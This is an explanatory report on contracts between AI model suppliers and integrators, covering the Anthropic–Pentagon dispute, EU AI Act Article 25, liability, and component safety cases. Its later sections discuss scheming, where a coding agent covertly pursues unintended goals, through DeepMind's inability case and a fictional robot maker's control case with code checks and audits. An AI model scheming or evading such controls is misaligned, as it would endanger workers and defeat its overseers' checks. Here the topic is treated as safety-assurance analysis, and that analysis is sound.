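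On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

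### The contractor in the middle

In 2026 the department ordered officials to add two clauses on AI to its contracts. The first, in January, was the "any lawful use" clause. The second came on 5 March, when the department's chief information officer told officials to write a ban on Anthropic's products into all current and future contracts with defence firms, and to remove those products from department systems within 180 days.

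The January clause can conflict with a contractor's obligations to its model supplier. Suppose a firm sells the department a document search tool built on a model whose supplier prohibits mass surveillance. The supplier's terms require the firm to keep customers from using the tool that way, while the department's clause requires it to allow any lawful use. If the department then wants to use the tool for mass surveillance that is lawful, the firm has to break one contract or the other. It can avoid this only by comparing the two sets of terms before it signs the second contract, and then getting the supplier's consent, telling the department about the limit, or choosing another model.

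A contract clause that allows any lawful use of a model also doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well in each use. A hospital could lawfully use a general chatbot to calculate children's drug doses, whether or not the chatbot does so reliably. A customer that insists on such a clause therefore takes on the job of testing each use, and would be wise to ask the supplier for everything it knows about the model's weaknesses. Suppliers may disclose less if they fear that a customer will treat the warning as disloyalty.

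Questions can also get distorted when they pass through an intermediary. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had asked a software vendor that supported the department's operations, not the department itself. The official record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or morality. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still gave the episode as one reason for his distrust, and the Washington judges also cited the dispute. A contract could name the people at each firm who may raise such questions and state that asking one does not interrupt the service.

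After the ban, contractors did not know how far it reached. Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. The regulations under section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only "incidental to a contract", but Hegseth's announcement made no such exception. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One of its partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration.

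### Losing access to a model

An integrator can lose a model if the supplier withdraws it, a customer forbids it, or a government orders everyone to stop using it. Anthropic cut off access for Belo, the Argentine start-up, without warning. OpenAI gave notice that it would end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. Notice gives a customer time to test a replacement, but the supplier still decides whether to end access.

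| Who lost the model | Who ended its use | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Belo | Anthropic | None |
| Cursor | OpenAI | Advance notice |
| Office of Personnel Management | The agency itself, after the president's order | None |
| Department of Defense | The department itself | 180 days |

The civilian agencies show how badly a sudden stop can go even when the supplier is willing to continue. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude and, on 2 March, told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which it should have done before switching anything off.

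The defence department gave itself more time to replace Claude because it needed it. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Amodei had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. A contract term could have secured that help without relying on threats or goodwill, by setting how long the supplier must continue after either side gives notice, the price, and the amount of technical support.

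Suppliers have a fair objection to long notice periods because they sometimes need to stop a dangerous use immediately, as OpenAI did when it cut off the maker of the Kumma bear. Under a 90-day notice period with no exceptions, the maker would have kept its access through Christmas. A contract for a safety-critical system could let the supplier suspend the dangerous function immediately while the rest keeps running. It could also require the supplier to give a reason and the phone number of someone who can reverse the decision.

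### What to have ready before a model goes

The invented clinic with the triage model would need a way to work without any model. If it receives 300 messages a day and a nurse takes a minute to read each one, replacing the model takes five hours of nursing time a day. The clinic can plan for that only if some nurses still know how to sort messages by urgency. It should disconnect the model on an ordinary working day once or twice a year as a drill.

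A drill may also show that nobody notices when the model the clinic tested stops responding. Some software automatically switches to an older or cheaper model, and users keep getting fluent answers. The screen should show nurses which model is running, and the clinic should put the backup through the same acceptance test as the main model.

A moving machine needs a faster safeguard than staff on a rota. If a warehouse robot relies on a hosted model to plan its route, it has to be able to stop safely using only its onboard software and sensors when the model doesn't respond. The maker can test this by cutting the network connection while the robot is carrying a load towards a dummy.

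The clinic should keep its own copies of the 600 labelled test messages, the 50 extra chest-pain messages, the prompts, the filter settings, and past results, because it needs them to replace the model and can easily lose them along with its account. It also needs a list of every product that contains the model, including products bought from other firms, because a backup sold under another name won't help if it also runs on Claude.

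Suppose the clinic needs eight weeks to switch models: two to adapt the prompts and filter, one for the acceptance test, four to run the new model alongside the old one, and one to train the staff. If its supplier has to give only two weeks' notice, nurses or an approved backup must cover the other six, and the clinic can't run the two models side by side for most of that time. It could negotiate for longer notice, or adapt the prompts and filter and run the acceptance test now, while it still has access to its current model.

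## The EU AI Act's rule on agreements between suppliers and integrators

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires a firm that builds a high-risk AI system to have written agreements with the companies that supply the system's parts. These agreements must secure the information, access and help the firm needs to meet its legal duties. Article 25 also determines who has those duties after someone rebrands the system, alters it or puts it to a new use. The EU amended the article in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current text.

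Under the Act, a system's "provider" is the firm legally responsible for it, usually the integrator. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

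A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triaging emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The technical standards that firms were supposed to follow were not ready in time, and neither were some of the national authorities. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), therefore postponed the duties, including those in Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

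A triage system that is also a medical device may belong to both groups. In that case the maker follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but planning for the earlier date is safer.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant design change ends this exemption, which gives makers a reason to put off improvements. This is also awkward for anyone who relies on a hosted model, because the supplier may change the model without asking. The law's recitals don't specify whether a supplier's update counts as a change to the integrator's design.

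The amending law also removed machinery, including industrial robots, from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The law's list of AI Act provisions to carry over includes risk management, logging, monitoring and incident reporting, but not Article 25. Unless the Commission adds a similar rule, a robot maker will have to investigate and report serious incidents without a legal right to its model supplier's help.

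### Who becomes the provider

A company that did not build a system can still become its provider. Under the first paragraph of Article 25, this happens to a hospital group, for example, if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. (A contract may divide the duties differently.)
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
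- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, for instance by using a general chatbot to rank emergency patients.

Under the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A maker can therefore have some changes assessed in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans allow.

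The chatbot example is the one most likely to catch people out. Staff who start pasting patients' messages into a general assistant are unlikely to think of their employer as a manufacturer. But Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, thinks that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would likely count as changing its purpose. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper.)

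Once a new provider takes over, the second paragraph releases the original provider from the provider's duties for that specific system. The original provider must still cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 law, this includes, where relevant, handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing.

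The original provider can avoid the duties to cooperate and to hand over documentation by clearly stating that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The old exemption mentioned only the documentation duty, but the new wording clearly covers both. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough. A hospital that overlooked it and turned the system into a high-risk one would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the original provider's help.

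Under the third paragraph, a manufacturer that sells a product under its own name with a high-risk AI safety component inside is the provider of that component. The same applies if the AI goes into service under the manufacturer's name after the product has been sold. For example, an infusion pump maker that buys a dosing model can't leave the provider's duties to the firm that trained it.

### The written agreement

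The fourth paragraph covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. It requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, "technical access" and other help the supplier will give, in line with the current state of the art. The 2026 law added "AI model" to the list of what suppliers provide. Schnurr had already counted models as components a month earlier, so the addition mostly confirms how people read the rule.

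The paragraph sets no deadlines, prices or standard clauses. The Commission's AI Office may publish model terms, but using them would be voluntary. Schnurr reads the duty itself as mandatory, so a supplier within its scope can't get the integrator to waive it, though the two can decide how to carry it out.

The rule is less clear about which suppliers it covers. Suppose an integrator rents a model through a cloud company and never deals with the model's developer. On its face, the rule calls for an agreement between the integrator and every supplier, including the developer. Schnurr argues that this is often impossible. An AI agent may call a web search service while it runs, and the search company can't sign an agreement when it doesn't know who the customer is or how the service is being used.

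Schnurr recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the integrator concerning the high-risk system. Each of them would then get the information it needs from its own suppliers and pass it down the chain. This is more practical, but it leaves the integrator dependent on contracts it can't see. If the cloud company's agreement with the developer doesn't entitle the cloud company to failure reports, it has none to pass on. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 largely leaves out these agreements further up the chain, and he asks for guidance on them.

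Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. Whisper probably isn't one, because it only transcribes and translates speech. If so, OpenAI would have no obligations under this paragraph to a scribe maker that downloads it.

At least as worded, the rule requires the developer of an open general-purpose model to make an agreement with the integrator. But a firm that downloads published weights normally accepts a licence and has no further dealings with the developer. Under Schnurr's recommendation, such a developer would rarely have any duty, and the special treatment of general-purpose models would make little difference, a problem he doesn't resolve in his paper.

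The fifth paragraph protects trade secrets and intellectual property, but it refers only to the second and third paragraphs. The third doesn't require anyone to share information, and the reference leaves out the fourth, which does. This may be a drafting error. Recital 88 of the Act, which Schnurr cites, says that suppliers' information sharing should not compromise their trade secrets, so a supplier could probably rely on the recital.

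### What model developers already have to tell integrators

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limits, whether or not anyone uses the model for high-risk purposes. The documentation includes the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum length of its inputs, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The article took effect in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

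The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of developers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of those developers have signed a voluntary code of practice. The code comes with a documentation template, which Schnurr considers a natural starting point for integrators' requests.

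The developer's documentation is only a starting point because the developer writes one document for everyone. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a developer has to document known biases in its training data but not how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. A medical triage firm would likewise learn how long a patient's message can be, but not how often the model underrates chest pain in younger women.

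An integrator that retrains a model may become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties under Article 53. Commission guidelines published in July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the integrator can't find out that amount, fixed thresholds apply, the lowest of which is about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

Few integrators will come close. Suppose a firm trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 50,000 triage notes of 500 tokens each, which makes 25 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

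6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10⁶) = 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is less than 1/2,000 of the lowest threshold. The firm is still the provider of its triage system, but it doesn't take on the model developer's duties.

### A triage system made from three firms' parts

Suppose this firm has 20 employees and sells its system to hospitals. Patients arriving at an emergency department type their symptoms into a tablet, and the system ranks the patients by urgency for the nurses. A large developer hosts the model, and another company supplies a safety filter that blocks abusive messages and messages about self-harm before they reach the model.

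A man types that he has taken forty tablets. The filter blocks his message, as its maker designed it to, so the model receives an empty text and ranks him last. Neither the model nor the filter has malfunctioned. The firm's tests missed the problem because they used only messages about injuries and illnesses.

The firm could have found this fault by sending 50 messages about overdoses and assaults through the finished system and checking that every one reached a nurse. It would have known to do so if the filter's maker had told it which subjects the filter blocks and what the filter passes on when it does. In plain words, the firm needs terms like these from both suppliers:

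- **Conditions of use:** You will state which languages, message lengths and subjects you have tested, and whether you allow your product to be used for triage.
- **Known failures:** You will list the faults you know of that could affect how our system handles a patient's message, and keep the list up to date.
- **Notice of changes:** You will tell us 60 days before you change the model, the filter, the serving software or the settings, and keep the old version running until then.
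- **Testing and audit:** We may test your product with and without its filters. Once a year, an independent auditor may inspect your test records.
- **Logs:** For each request you will record the version, the settings and anything you blocked, keep the record for a year and give it to us when we ask.
- **Incident notice:** You will tell us within 24 hours if you learn of a fault that could cause a wrong ranking, even if another customer found it.
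- **Subcontractors:** You will name the companies whose models and computers you rely on, and tell us before you replace one.
- **Continuity:** You will give us eight weeks' notice before ending the service, unless you have to stop an immediate danger.
- **Liability:** If a defect in your product injures a patient, you will cover our losses up to an agreed limit.

Article 25 doesn't list any of these terms. A term is required only as far as the firm needs it to fulfil a specific duty under the Act. The table therefore matches terms to duties, largely following Schnurr. The last column is a forecast based on a large supplier's incentives.

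| Term | Duty under the Act that it serves | Large supplier's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Risk management | Agrees, or excludes medical use altogether |
| Known failures | Risk management, accuracy | Refers the firm to its published documentation |
| Notice of changes | Consistent accuracy, monitoring | Agrees for new model versions but not for serving software |
| Right to test | Accuracy | Agrees, but keeps its own filter on |
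| Right to audit | None directly; left to bargaining | Offers an outside auditor's certificate instead |
| Logs | Record-keeping, monitoring | Agrees to keep them for a short time |
| Incident notice | Incident reporting, monitoring | Agrees for its own service but not for other customers' incidents |
| Subcontractors | None directly; left to bargaining | Publishes a list but won't accept a veto |
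| Continuity | None; left to bargaining | Offers its standard notice period |
| Liability | None; left to bargaining | Limits its payments to the fees it has received |

The small firm can't win every point, so it should first seek notice of changes and incidents. According to Schnurr, a supplier should at least provide whatever the integrator needs for compliance and can't reasonably find out for itself. The firm can't discover by testing that the developer will change its serving software next month, or that a hospital in another country has just had a patient ranked wrongly. But it can use its own labelled messages to measure how often the model misses urgent chest pain, so it has a weak claim to have the developer do that.

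Logs are almost as important. A provider has to keep its system's logs only if they are under its control, and Schnurr notes that customers of a hosted service typically can't see the supplier's logs. After the overdose case, the triage firm's own records would show the incoming message and the low ranking it received. Without the filter maker's log, the firm might blame the model and leave the fault unfixed.

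It is less clear whether Article 25 covers a right to audit. Its "technical access" clearly covers some testing, and a firm could argue that it also covers the supplier's test records, but it is hard to read as a right to visit the supplier's offices or question the staff. For a small integrator, a report by a competent outside auditor may be more useful than a visit, provided the auditor examined the version and settings the integrator uses.

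The list of subcontractors could reveal that the filter's maker relies on the same model as the triage system. The two would then be likely to miss the same problems. Article 25 doesn't mention subcontractors, but the firm could ask for the list as part of its risk management.

### Who pays if a patient is injured

The AI Act's duties aim to prevent harm. Compensation falls under the EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. Member states apply the directive through their own laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or accesses it over a network. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the manufacturers of both are liable, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either.

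The man in the emergency department, or his family, would have to prove that the system was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. They would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive helps claimants further because it is very hard for an outsider to show what went wrong inside an AI system. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

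- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The defendant may rebut either presumption.

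The triage firm would be in a weak position, since its system ranked a man in mortal danger last. The filter's maker would have a better defence, because a component maker isn't liable if the defect lies in the design of the finished product, and this filter did what its maker said it would do. The outcome might change if the maker had advertised the filter for hospitals, so the conditions of use matter in court as well as in testing.

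No contract can take away an injured person's rights under the directive. The firms can only agree on how to divide the cost of compensation between themselves. The directive allows an integrator to waive its claim against a component maker if the component is software and its maker was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market. A small filter company might well ask for this waiver, and the triage firm should then expect to bear the cost of the filter's defects itself.

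The new liability rules take effect before Article 25. A firm that sells a triage system in January 2027 comes under the liability rules, but Article 25 will not require its suppliers to make an agreement with it until December of that year. For almost a year, the firm can be liable for a defect in the model while its only legal right to information from the developer is to the general documentation under Article 53. For Annex I products, the gap is nearly 20 months. Until Article 25 applies, firms selling these systems have to get any other information they need by contract.

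### Bargaining with a large supplier

The triage firm has little to bargain with. If it pays the developer €40,000 a year, a €2 million claim for one injured patient would equal 50 years of fees. No developer would accept that risk at that price. The firm will probably do better to buy insurance and focus its negotiations on information, which costs the developer much less to provide.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, also expect suppliers to resist promises about AI agents' performance because the main risk, that an agent does something unexpected and unwanted, is so unpredictable. That is a good reason to refuse a guarantee that an agent will never make a serious mistake, but not to refuse the rest of the list. A supplier can keep logs, announce changes and report failures after they happen without predicting an agent's behaviour, and customers, if anything, need those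 terms more when the product is hard to predict.

Reed and colleagues also doubt that contracts can provide all the necessary knowledge. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the customer will use it, and the customer has the opposite problem. If the triage firm had never thought about overdoses, it wouldn't have asked how the filter handles them. Schnurr's answer is to combine information the integrator requests with information the supplier volunteers. Volunteered information helps only if the supplier knows enough about the product to recognise what matters, so the firm should begin by telling its suppliers, in some detail, what the system does and who uses it.

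British financial regulation shows how a regulator can strengthen a customer's bargaining position. Under the outsourcing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which Reed and colleagues describe, a bank that outsources its IT must make sure that the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to the data and premises they need. The rules bind only the bank, but suppliers that wanted banks as customers had to accept them, and many began to offer special terms for financial firms.

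The FCA's rules on audits go further than Article 25 because they cover premises as well as data. They also work partly because banks are valuable customers who all have to ask for the same thing. Makers of medical AI are mostly smaller, but Article 25 could have a similar effect if thousands of integrators began sending suppliers the same request in 2027. The AI Office's voluntary model terms would help, because a small firm has a better chance of getting a supplier to accept a published standard clause than one its own lawyer wrote. Large hospitals could also help by refusing to buy systems whose makers lack such terms, much as the Pentagon used its buying power to insist on an "any lawful use" clause.

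Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. The Treasury may designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. The company must then assess itself every year, test its response to failure scenarios and take part in incident exercises. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI suppliers to come under this regime by the end of the year. They warn that foreign governments may object, and that a supplier could face contradictory rules from many national regulators. The regime exists to protect the financial system, so a supplier would not be designated just because its model failed one hospital's patients.

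### The case against demanding too much

Answering integrators' questions costs suppliers money. If a developer has 2,000 high-risk customers and each sends 40 questions that take an hour apiece, answering them takes 80,000 hours, or about 45 people working full time for a year. Some developers could afford this, but a small filter company could not. Schnurr warns that many vague requests would also delay answers to important ones. He thinks suppliers should be free to decline any request that isn't tied to a specific duty, and that integrators should be able to ask for more about components that strongly affect the system's risks.

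Much of the work comes from answering the same questions repeatedly. If 30 of the 40 questions are the same for everyone, the developer can publish those answers once, state which version they apply to, and reduce the yearly work to 20,000 hours. Schnurr recommends publishing general information this way and exchanging information privately only when it is sensitive or specific to one customer.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Detailed performance figures can help a competitor, and a list of unfixed weaknesses can help an attacker. If a filter maker told every customer which phrases its filter misses, those phrases would soon appear on the internet. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk, but they become less effective as more customers sign them.

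Schnurr suggests that the supplier show its most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted private company, which would check it and keep it confidential. For example, an independent laboratory could test the filter on a secret set of messages about overdoses and tell the triage firm only how many the filter blocked. Article 25 allows the firms to arrange this by contract, since the integrator still receives the result. Sending the information only to a regulator is more doubtful, because the Act frames the supplier's duty as owed to the integrator. Schnurr thinks official guidance would be needed on when doing so satisfies the duty.

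Schnurr argues that suppliers should be free to rule out high-risk uses of their products, as long as they don't accept those uses in practice. But he warns that suppliers who find their legal duties uncertain or excessive may withhold their products from fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. If the best models came with a ban on medical use, the triage firm might have better paperwork but have to build on a weaker model, which could leave its patients worse off.

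This argument makes a good case for clear limits on what integrators can ask, but not for leaving everything to bargaining. Schnurr himself points out that differences in power and information can prevent a workable agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may break down just after a serious incident, when each firm has a reason to protect itself. The Act requires the provider to investigate the incident but places no matching duty on suppliers, except through the written agreement. The triage firm should therefore settle before its first sale who will hand over which logs, and how quickly.

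## A proposal: safety cases for components, tried on a robot maker

A contract can get an integrator information about a supplier's part, but the integrator still has to work out whether the finished system will be safe. In older industries, the supplier routinely states the conditions under which its part works safely, and the integrator checks that its system meets them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to do the same with an AI model. They imagined a robot maker called RobotCorp and attempted to reuse a safety case Google DeepMind had published for one of its models. They could reuse little of it, and they recommend that AI developers write safety cases their customers can use.

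### How car makers rely on parts they did not build

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which car will contain it. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier must make assumptions about the car and write them down.

Suppose a chip maker sells a controller for electric steering, assuming that the car will switch to a safe state within 50 milliseconds of the chip reporting an internal error. The car maker measures the delay in its own car and gets 80 milliseconds, so it can't rely on the supplier's certificate alone. It has to speed up the car's response, ask for a different chip, or show that the longer delay does no harm.

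The supplier puts its assumptions in a safety manual. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, the manual describes the limits on a part's use and the work the integrator has to do. When firms develop a system together, a development interface agreement states who does each analysis and test and which documents the firms exchange, so that neither can assume the other did a check.

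ISO 26262 mainly deals with parts that malfunction. A neural network can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning, because it was never good enough in that lighting. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such weaknesses and treats separately developed parts in much the same way as ISO 26262. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies ISO 21448 to software that plans a car's path. The supplier documents what triggers the software's failures and how often they may occur, and the car maker checks whether the assumptions hold in the whole vehicle.

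The car industry's practice is less orderly than its standards suggest. Soon after ISO 26262 appeared, *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) described problems in applying the idea across car makers, their suppliers and chip makers. *ATRIUM* (2020) points out that the aviation standard ARP4754A requires engineers to track the assumptions behind their design decisions, while ISO 26262 sets no requirements for a car's preliminary architectural assumptions.

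### Assume and guarantee

The logic behind these standards fits in one line:

If the system meets assumptions A, the component guarantees G.

Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and they call the pair of A and G a contract, although it is a technical statement rather than a legal one. It divides the work as follows:

- The supplier shows that the component delivers G whenever A holds.
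- The integrator shows that A holds in the finished system.
- The integrator also shows that G, together with the other components' guarantees, makes the system safe enough.

*Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) adds a level of confidence to each guarantee. Its example is a pressure sensor that works less well at very low temperatures. A factory at room temperature can rely on the sensor's guarantee, but a cold store may need a different sensor.

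If A fails, the component may still work, but nobody has shown that it will. Uber's emergency design in Tempe relied on an attentive operator and offered very little protection once she looked away.

One component's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption, as when a camera supplies the sharp images that a detector needs. But suppose a model's developer assumes that a filter will remove dangerous requests, while the filter's maker assumes that the model will refuse any that the filter misses. A reader who compares the two contracts can see that each guarantee depends on the other, so neither has been established.

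### The safety case RobotCorp tried to reuse

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For example, the claim might be that a robot arm can't crush a worker's hand, and the evidence might be force measurements. The argument would be the reasoning that shows those measurements are enough. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. A component safety case does this for one part and states the assumptions that must hold for an integrator to rely on it.

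DeepMind's case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In outline, DeepMind argues:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Judging by its results on test tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the necessary stealth or awareness.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

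RobotCorp is a fictional company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product code, which should make development faster and cheaper. The researchers chose this older model because DeepMind had published a safety case for it.

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the trial for 12 weeks. They played the experts who write the safety argument and the manager who decides. The trial used no robots or real code, so it can show whether the argument holds together but not whether RobotCorp's safeguards would work. It focused mainly on how a decision-maker can show that she understands a safety case.

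### What carried over and what did not

DeepMind had written its case for a different place and a different scale of harm:

| | DeepMind's case | What RobotCorp needed |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Inside Google | Product development at a robot maker |
| Oversight | Google's | Its own |
| Harm covered | "Severe harm", which DeepMind's paper did not define | A loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |

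Outside reviewers took severe harm to mean a loss above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. A robot that killed one worker would fall far below those thresholds. Even with perfect proof that Gemini can't cause a billion-dollar disaster, RobotCorp would not have known whether its robots were safe to stand next to.

The difference in oversight matters more. DeepMind's first step assumes that oversight good enough for employees would also stop any model without exceptional stealth. A customer who buys the model doesn't get Google's oversight with it. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that DeepMind had really written a control case, in which people's precautions keep the model safe, not an inability case, in which the model could do no harm even without those precautions. In the terms used above, Google's oversight belonged to A, and RobotCorp could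 not supply it.

The case also had unresolved defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team led by Stephen Barrett, found that DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks the relevant abilities in real use. The team also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

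CrowdStrike is a good counter-example for a coding agent, because the agent's work reaches customers in the same way. The reviewers' other example is weaker, because the 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million, less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it only as research. Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both the review and the RobotCorp trial, so the trial doesn't independently confirm the review.

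RobotCorp's team kept DeepMind's argument as one of three supports for its own case, but expects to remove it from any later version. The other two are physical limits on the robot that the agent's code can't override, and checks on the code before it enters the product. Of the 18 defeaters recorded against the whole case, 11 concern DeepMind's argument. These 11 were probably the most useful thing the team inherited, because they showed where it needed its own safeguards.

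The rebuilt case aims to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team divided this figure between misuse by people, honest mistakes by the agent, and scheming:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

The team developed only the scheming part and left the others to separate safety cases, though mistakes might well be the more pressing worry for a real robot maker. The team acknowledges that it did not derive the 1 in 10,000 from anything. Scheming could do harm through the product code or through the agent's actions on the company's own systems, but the draft mistakenly allots the full 1 in 40,000 to product code and leaves nothing for those actions. Readers can spot this error because the team wrote the numbers down.

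Nobody had gathered evidence for the new safeguards, so the team asked the manager to decide whether to keep paying for safeguards and tests that might justify deploying the agent later, instead of whether to deploy it now. That is a sensible decision to put to a manager, but it leaves open whether such a company can use a coding agent safely.

### Code in robots already sold

If RobotCorp catches its agent scheming, it can suspend the agent and remove its recent work from unreleased software, but these steps don't affect the code in robots that customers already own. The team counts harm over the lifetime of the products, so the safety case has to cover that code too.

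Suppose RobotCorp sells 400 robots containing code from one three-month period, and each runs 2,000 hours a year for ten years, a total of 8 million hours. A hidden fault that causes a dangerous movement once in a million hours would cause about eight such movements, but a 1,000-hour test would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it.

Barrett and colleagues concede that stopping the agent is not enough. They rely on the checks to keep most harmful code out of the product, and on the robot's physical limits to prevent injuries from the code that gets through. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent was scheming, it audits every released version containing that agent's code, and recalls or repairs robots if a version fails the audit. The company then has to estimate the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it.

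For this plan to work, RobotCorp has to record which agent wrote which code and which robots contain it. It has to keep those records for as long as the robots last, probably for years after the developer has retired the model. The top claim also needs clearer wording, because it limits harm "over the next 3 months" while the definition counts harm over the products' lifetime. Presumably the team means three months of coding, followed by years in which that code could cause harm.

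### What developers should supply

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers provide three things with a model:

- **Safety application conditions:** These are the assumptions under which the developer's safety claim holds, together with what the integrator must do. The term comes from railway engineering.
- **Failure and reliability analysis:** The developer describes how the model fails, and how often, so that integrators don't have to discover this by trial and error.
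- **Evidence tied to an identified configuration:** The developer publishes test results in a form that integrators can use in their own cases, and states exactly which version of the model it tested.

RobotCorp's case shows what the last of these involves. Its claim about code checks applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software, and permissions. If any of them changes, the agent can't add code to the product until the checks have passed their tests again, but it may still propose code, which keeps it partly useful. With a hosted model, RobotCorp would also need advance notice of changes or one of the statistical tests described earlier.

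Barrett and colleagues expect that developers will soon be unable to argue that their most capable models lack the ability to scheme. An argument that a model is safe because it shares its developer's aims would suit customers just as well, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that makes it. Developers can still publish conditions of use and failure rates without claiming that the model is safe everywhere, just as a chip maker doesn't claim that every car containing its chip is safe.

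### A test plan for one component

Stated assumptions are useful partly because an integrator can turn them into a list of tests. Suppose RobotCorp buys a camera-based detector that tells a robot arm when to stop. The supplier guarantees that when a person comes within 3 metres, the detector will report them within 0.2 seconds, missing no more than 1 approach in 1,000. The guarantee depends on the assumptions in this invented table:

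| Supplier's assumption | How RobotCorp tests it | What happens if it fails | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light is at least 200 lux | Measures the darkest corner on the night shift | A light sensor slows the arm to a harmless speed | New lamps, a new site, or a new limit from the supplier |
| At least half of the person is visible | Moves a dummy around every pallet and pillar | RobotCorp adds a camera or a fence | A new floor layout or model version |
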